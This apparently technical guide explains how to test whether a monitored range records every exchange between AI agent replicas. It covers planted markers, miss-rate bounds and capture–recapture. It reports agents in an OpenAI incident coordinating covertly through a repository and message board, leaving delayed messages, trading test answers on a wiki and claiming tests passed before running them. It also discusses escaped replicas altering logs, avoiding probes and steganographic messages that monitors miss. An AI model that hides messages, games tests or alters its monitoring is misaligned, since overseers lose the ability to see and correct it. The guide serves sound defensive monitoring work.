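When records disagree, the operators should first look for an ordinary cause, such as lost packets or a wrong clock, because the disagreement alone does not show which record is wrong. In one of Ghosh's runs, the host's kernel counted two network packets that appeared in no other record, probably from a program checking for updates. If no ordinary explanation fits, the record that the replica had the least chance to influence is usually the most trustworthy.

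Automatic comparison alone is not enough to interpret the record. In an earlier set of runs, Ghosh's fixed rules, applied to the host's records, caught 27 of 55 cheats, while a language model that read the full record caught all 55. However, the language model did not flag five later runs in which an agent claimed that its tests had passed before running them. The signed record contained all five claims, but the original rules identified only one. The agent corrected all five before it finished. It makes sense to use both the rules and the language model, and to give the model the protected record instead of a copy that the replica can edit.

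### Why a shared host or administrator account removes the benefit

Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance of secretly altering the proxy log and a 1% chance of secretly altering the packet capture. If these events are independent, the chance of both is 0.01%. But if one administrator account controls both records, and the intruder has a 1% chance of stealing it, the chance that the intruder can alter both is 1%. The second record then protects against faults but not against that theft.

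The illustrative range has this weakness because the repository shares the first host with ten replicas. If the recording proxy also runs there, a replica that escaped to the host could alter the capture at the host's virtual switch, the proxy log, the repository's log and the sensors of all ten replicas. These sources might then all show the same false events.

If the proxy ran on a separate machine, the escaped replica would not control it, and every request to the repository would have to leave the host through a cable, where a physical tap could record it. The tap would still miss direct connections between replicas on that host.

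The hypervisors, the proxy and the collector should each have their own administrator accounts, preferably held by different people. Since the incident, OpenAI has similarly recommended several overlapping, independent controls for each security goal, and it warns that models may attack the controls themselves.

Separate machines and accounts can still share a software flaw. On July 19, OpenAI's agents gained full control of a machine through a recently published flaw in its version of Linux. If the proxy and the collector had the same flaw and the agents could reach both, the same attack might work on both. The operators can reduce this risk by running different software on the two machines, installing security updates promptly, and making the one-way link the only connection between the range and the collector.

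## How can a team test whether the coverage is complete?

Coverage is the share of changes to shared resources, and observations of them, that leave a usable record. A team can't calculate coverage from the records alone, because it doesn't know how many events left no record. It can instead stage a known number of exchanges and check how many of them were recorded.

### Planting known exchanges

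Before the run, the operators start two scripted test clients in the replicas' virtual machines. The clients exchange markers, which are random strings such as `k7vq2mxe` that are very unlikely to appear by chance. Each test goes as follows:

1. The orchestrator picks a row of the shared resource matrix, an operation that can modify that attribute and an operation that can reference it.
2. One client writes a new marker with the modifying operation, and the other reads it with the referencing operation.
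3. The orchestrator saves what happened in a list that the analysis software cannot read.
4. The analysis software joins the range's records and lists every write–read pair it finds, with the writer, reader, times and content.
5. The operators compare the two lists.

Leaving out response time, the illustrative range's matrix has 44 combinations of one operation that modifies an attribute and one that references the same attribute. Each combination should be tested in four placements, with both clients on the first host, both on the second, and one on each host in either direction, because the packets pass different recorders. That makes 176 tests, and the target database would add more.

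Some attributes, such as free disk space, can't hold a string. To test disk space, one client can randomly fill the disk or leave room at each of eight steps, while the other tries an upload after each step. The software passes if it recovers the pattern, which a random guess would match with a probability of 1 in 256.

The software must not be given the markers. If it could search for `k7vq2mxe`, it might find a record it would overlook in a real run, when nobody knows what a message will look like. Some tests should also contain activity but no exchange, such as a write that nobody reads or a read of a neighbouring directory. Software that linked every write to every later read would find all the planted pairs but fail these tests.

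The operators should then repeat every test under worse conditions. One such condition is heavy load, because packet recorders and host tracers both tend to lose records during bursts of activity. To create that load, the other machines can compile software and download large files at more than the expected rate.

To test a reset, one client writes a marker, the orchestrator restores that client's machine to a state saved before the write, and the other client then reads the marker. The sensor inside the reset machine may restart from an old record number, and the collector could then discard its new records as duplicates.

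Another test should leave behind a script that writes a marker an hour after the test's client finishes. In the OpenAI incident, METR found messages dated 30 minutes, two hours and three and a half hours after the relevant agents' transcripts ended.

### What 300 successes can prove

If the records miss a share *p* of all exchanges, the chance that they contain all *n* planted ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

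*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 exchanges, *p* is 0.0099, so a team that finds all 300 in the records can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. With no misses, the limit is approximately 3/*n*, so a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 exchanges with no misses. If one of the 300 were missing from the records, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

The 1% applies only to the mix of exchanges that the team planted. If 300 tests are spread over 44 combinations, each gets about seven, and seven successes out of seven are compatible with a miss rate of up to 35%. In practice the evidence is somewhat better, because many combinations share a recorder and a log. But if the replicas mainly use one combination, the team should test it several hundred times before claiming a 1% miss rate for it.

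The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a recorder fails for the same minute of every hour, which loses 1.7% of exchanges. A team that ran all 300 tests in one ten-minute batch would have an 82% chance of missing the failure. If it spread the tests randomly over the 72 hours, that chance would be under 1%.

Planted exchanges test only the channels already listed in the matrix. To look for missing channels, the operators can give a random word to people or agents who have not seen the matrix and ask them to pass it between two machines without leaving a pair in the joined records. Each success reveals a missing row or a fault in the recording. A failure is much weaker evidence, because the testers may have given up sooner than a replica with an impossible task would.

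### METR's sample of 100 messages

METR could not plant anything because the incident was already over. Instead, it traced 100 random messages from the main board back to its transcripts. It found the exact action for 93 and a probable author for six more.

Most of the incomplete traces are due to missing parts of transcripts. For example, one agent wrote two messages during periods that a container reset had erased from its transcript.

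METR found that 99 of the 100 sampled messages probably came from agents in the dataset, and concluded that those agents were behind well over 95% of the board's activity. The transcripts lacked some of what these agents had done, so METR estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the activity. With only 100 messages, the 95% lower confidence limits are about 95% for the agents' share and 87% for the transcripts' share. The sample therefore supports METR's figures, but not very precisely.

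An earlier version of this check exposed a serious gap. When METR had only about 285 transcripts, it identified who wrote three of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack in its sample. OpenAI searched the same transcripts in more detail and identified who wrote six. It then tried to trace about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and succeeded with 25% of them. These results led to the larger dataset.

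The difference between three and six shows that a failed trace doesn't always mean a record is missing, because the search may have been poor. The team can tell these apart by planting a marker, because it then knows where the record should be.

METR's check provides little evidence about channels outside the board. Even a larger sample would not have included messages that agents exchanged through another service. The transcripts had a similar bias, because OpenAI had selected most of them by searching for the board's location. An agent that used only another channel would probably have been missing from both datasets. Even on the board, METR sampled only from entries that began with "zz".

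Tracing every message in a known channel to its author does not reveal how many other channels exist. In September 2026, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding more sites in the following days, and Fortune (2026) put the number of additional websites at 12.

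### Estimating what two layers both missed

Planted markers test only the kinds of exchange the team thought of. To estimate how many of the replicas' own exchanges are missing, the team can compare two layers using capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that the decrypted packet capture contains 900 exchanges, the repository's own log contains 800, and 760 appear in both. The capture has found 760 of the log's 800, or 95%. If it has also found 95% of all exchanges, the total is

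900 × 800 / 760 ≈ 947

The two layers together contain 900 + 800 − 760 = 940 different exchanges, so about seven are missing from both.

This calculation assumes that an exchange missing from one layer is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. The assumption fails when both layers miss the same exchanges for the same reason. Suppose another 100 exchanges went through a directory on the host's disk, where neither the packet capture nor the repository's log could record them. The true total would be about 1,047, but the three counts and the estimate of 947 would not change. The team would believe it had recorded 99% of the exchanges when it had recorded 90%.

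The estimate is also too low if both layers lose records at the same times. In this example, each layer records everything in quiet hours and a random half of the exchanges in busy hours:

| | True number | Packet capture | Repository log | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet hours | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Busy hours | 500 | 250 | 250 | 125 | 500 |
| All hours together | 1,000 | 750 | 750 | 625 | 900 |

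The separate estimates add up to the correct total, but the combined estimate is 100 too low. The team should therefore make a separate estimate for each level of load and each service. Separate estimates would not help with the shared directory, because both counts for that directory would be zero.

Some errors raise the estimate instead. If the analyst failed to recognise 20 of the 760 shared exchanges as the same, the overlap would fall to 740 and the estimate would rise to 973. Once the team has checked the matching, it can reasonably treat the result as a rough minimum. The method works best with layers that fail for different reasons, such as a packet capture and the service's own log. Two logs written by the same proxy would agree almost perfectly even if both missed the same exchanges, so the team would learn almost nothing about coverage from comparing them.

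### Checks during the run

A range that passes every test beforehand can still lose coverage in hour 50. OpenAI argues that establishing security guarantees once is not enough, because several seemingly unrelated changes can combine over days or weeks to open a gap. Coverage can fail in the same way, and the agents in the range may make some of the changes.

Loss counters and heartbeats reveal many recorder failures. The team can use them to keep a table of which recorders were working in each hour, and limit any claim that two replicas had no contact to the hours with good records. But a gap can matter long after it ends. If the proxy stops recording for 20 minutes and replica 4 leaves a note in that time, another replica may read the note a day later.

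A read can reveal a write that was not recorded. Every file, name or property that a service returns should either appear in the snapshot from the start of the run or have a recorded origin. If a listing sent to replica 17 contains 130 names and only 129 meet that test, something created a name without leaving a record. Unexplained differences between snapshots reveal unrecorded writes to objects that nobody has read yet. Unrecorded reads are harder to notice because reading often changes nothing, so the team has to rely on planted reads and comparing layers.

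The team can keep planting test exchanges throughout the run, much as OpenAI plans to use automated probers to test its controls. An average of one every ten minutes would give 432 in 72 hours. If the recording captured them all, the team could put an upper bound of 0.7% on the miss rate for those kinds of exchange. The timing should be random so that the probes don't keep missing a periodic fault and agents can't predict and avoid them.

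Probes detect a complete failure quickly but are slow to detect a partial one. If a fault loses one exchange in ten, the team would need ten probes on average to notice it, which takes about 100 minutes. If it loses one in 100, the average is nearly 17 hours.

Probes can also disturb the experiment. At OpenAI, agents that found other agents' test files sometimes concluded that they were not alone. A replica that found a stream of random strings in the repository might conclude the same. The markers used during the run should therefore look like ordinary package names, and the test clients should remove them soon afterwards. The team should also check whether any replica saw one. Placing the probes where no replica can look would avoid the problem, but would test a slightly different route from the one the replicas use.

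### Recorded but not recognised

All these tests measure whether an exchange left a record, not whether anyone would recognise it as communication. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents first wrote a file to its package repository at 07:59 UTC on April 20, 2026, so some record of the event survived. Responders opened a security incident over the repository on July 5, 76 days later.

The agents in that case wrote in readable English. Steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text or data, is a harder case. Suppose replica 4 uploads an installation guide whose choice of words also encodes a password, and replica 17 downloads it. The records could include the full text, the identities of both replicas and the exact times, and an analyst would still see only an installation guide.

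*STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) tested defences against messages hidden in language models' answers. Rewriting every answer prevented full recovery of 103 of 104 messages hidden in the choice of synonyms. Rewriting only the answers flagged by a detector set to raise few false alarms prevented full recovery of just one. Since rewriting nearly always worked, the detector must have missed almost all the messages. A more sensitive setting gave better protection, but the system then altered 35 of 104 clean answers.

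A range for studying coordination would not normally rewrite what its replicas send, but it would have the same trouble detecting hidden messages. If replicas uploaded 3,000 innocent documents and the sensitive detector performed as it did in the experiment, analysts would have about 1,000 false alarms to read. The experiment used a few hiding methods that the researchers chose and ran themselves, so it did not measure how often agents would hide messages on their own.

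Earlier models had only limited skill at hiding messages. *NEST* (2026) reviews studies in which models could pass hidden messages when told to, but could reason effectively only in trivial ciphers. In one study, OpenAI's o1 hid messages of up to about 4.6 bits. That is very little text, but it is enough to pick one of 24 options that both replicas already have. Newer models may be able to hide more.

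Hidden messages are hard to detect partly because the usual approach compares a suspicious text with a known sample of innocent text, and a range may have no suitable sample. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) proposes measuring how useful the text is to different readers. If it improves the decisions of someone who can decode it more than those of someone who can't, it probably contains a hidden message.

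A range team could adapt this using the restart test for measuring influence, giving replica 17 the original guide in some runs and a paraphrase in others. If the replica uses the password only after reading the original, the guide probably contained a hidden message. If it behaves the same way in both cases, the test is inconclusive, because the message may have survived the paraphrase or the replica may not have needed the password yet. The team could then report that replica 17 received replica 4's guide, but not that the guide contained no hidden message.
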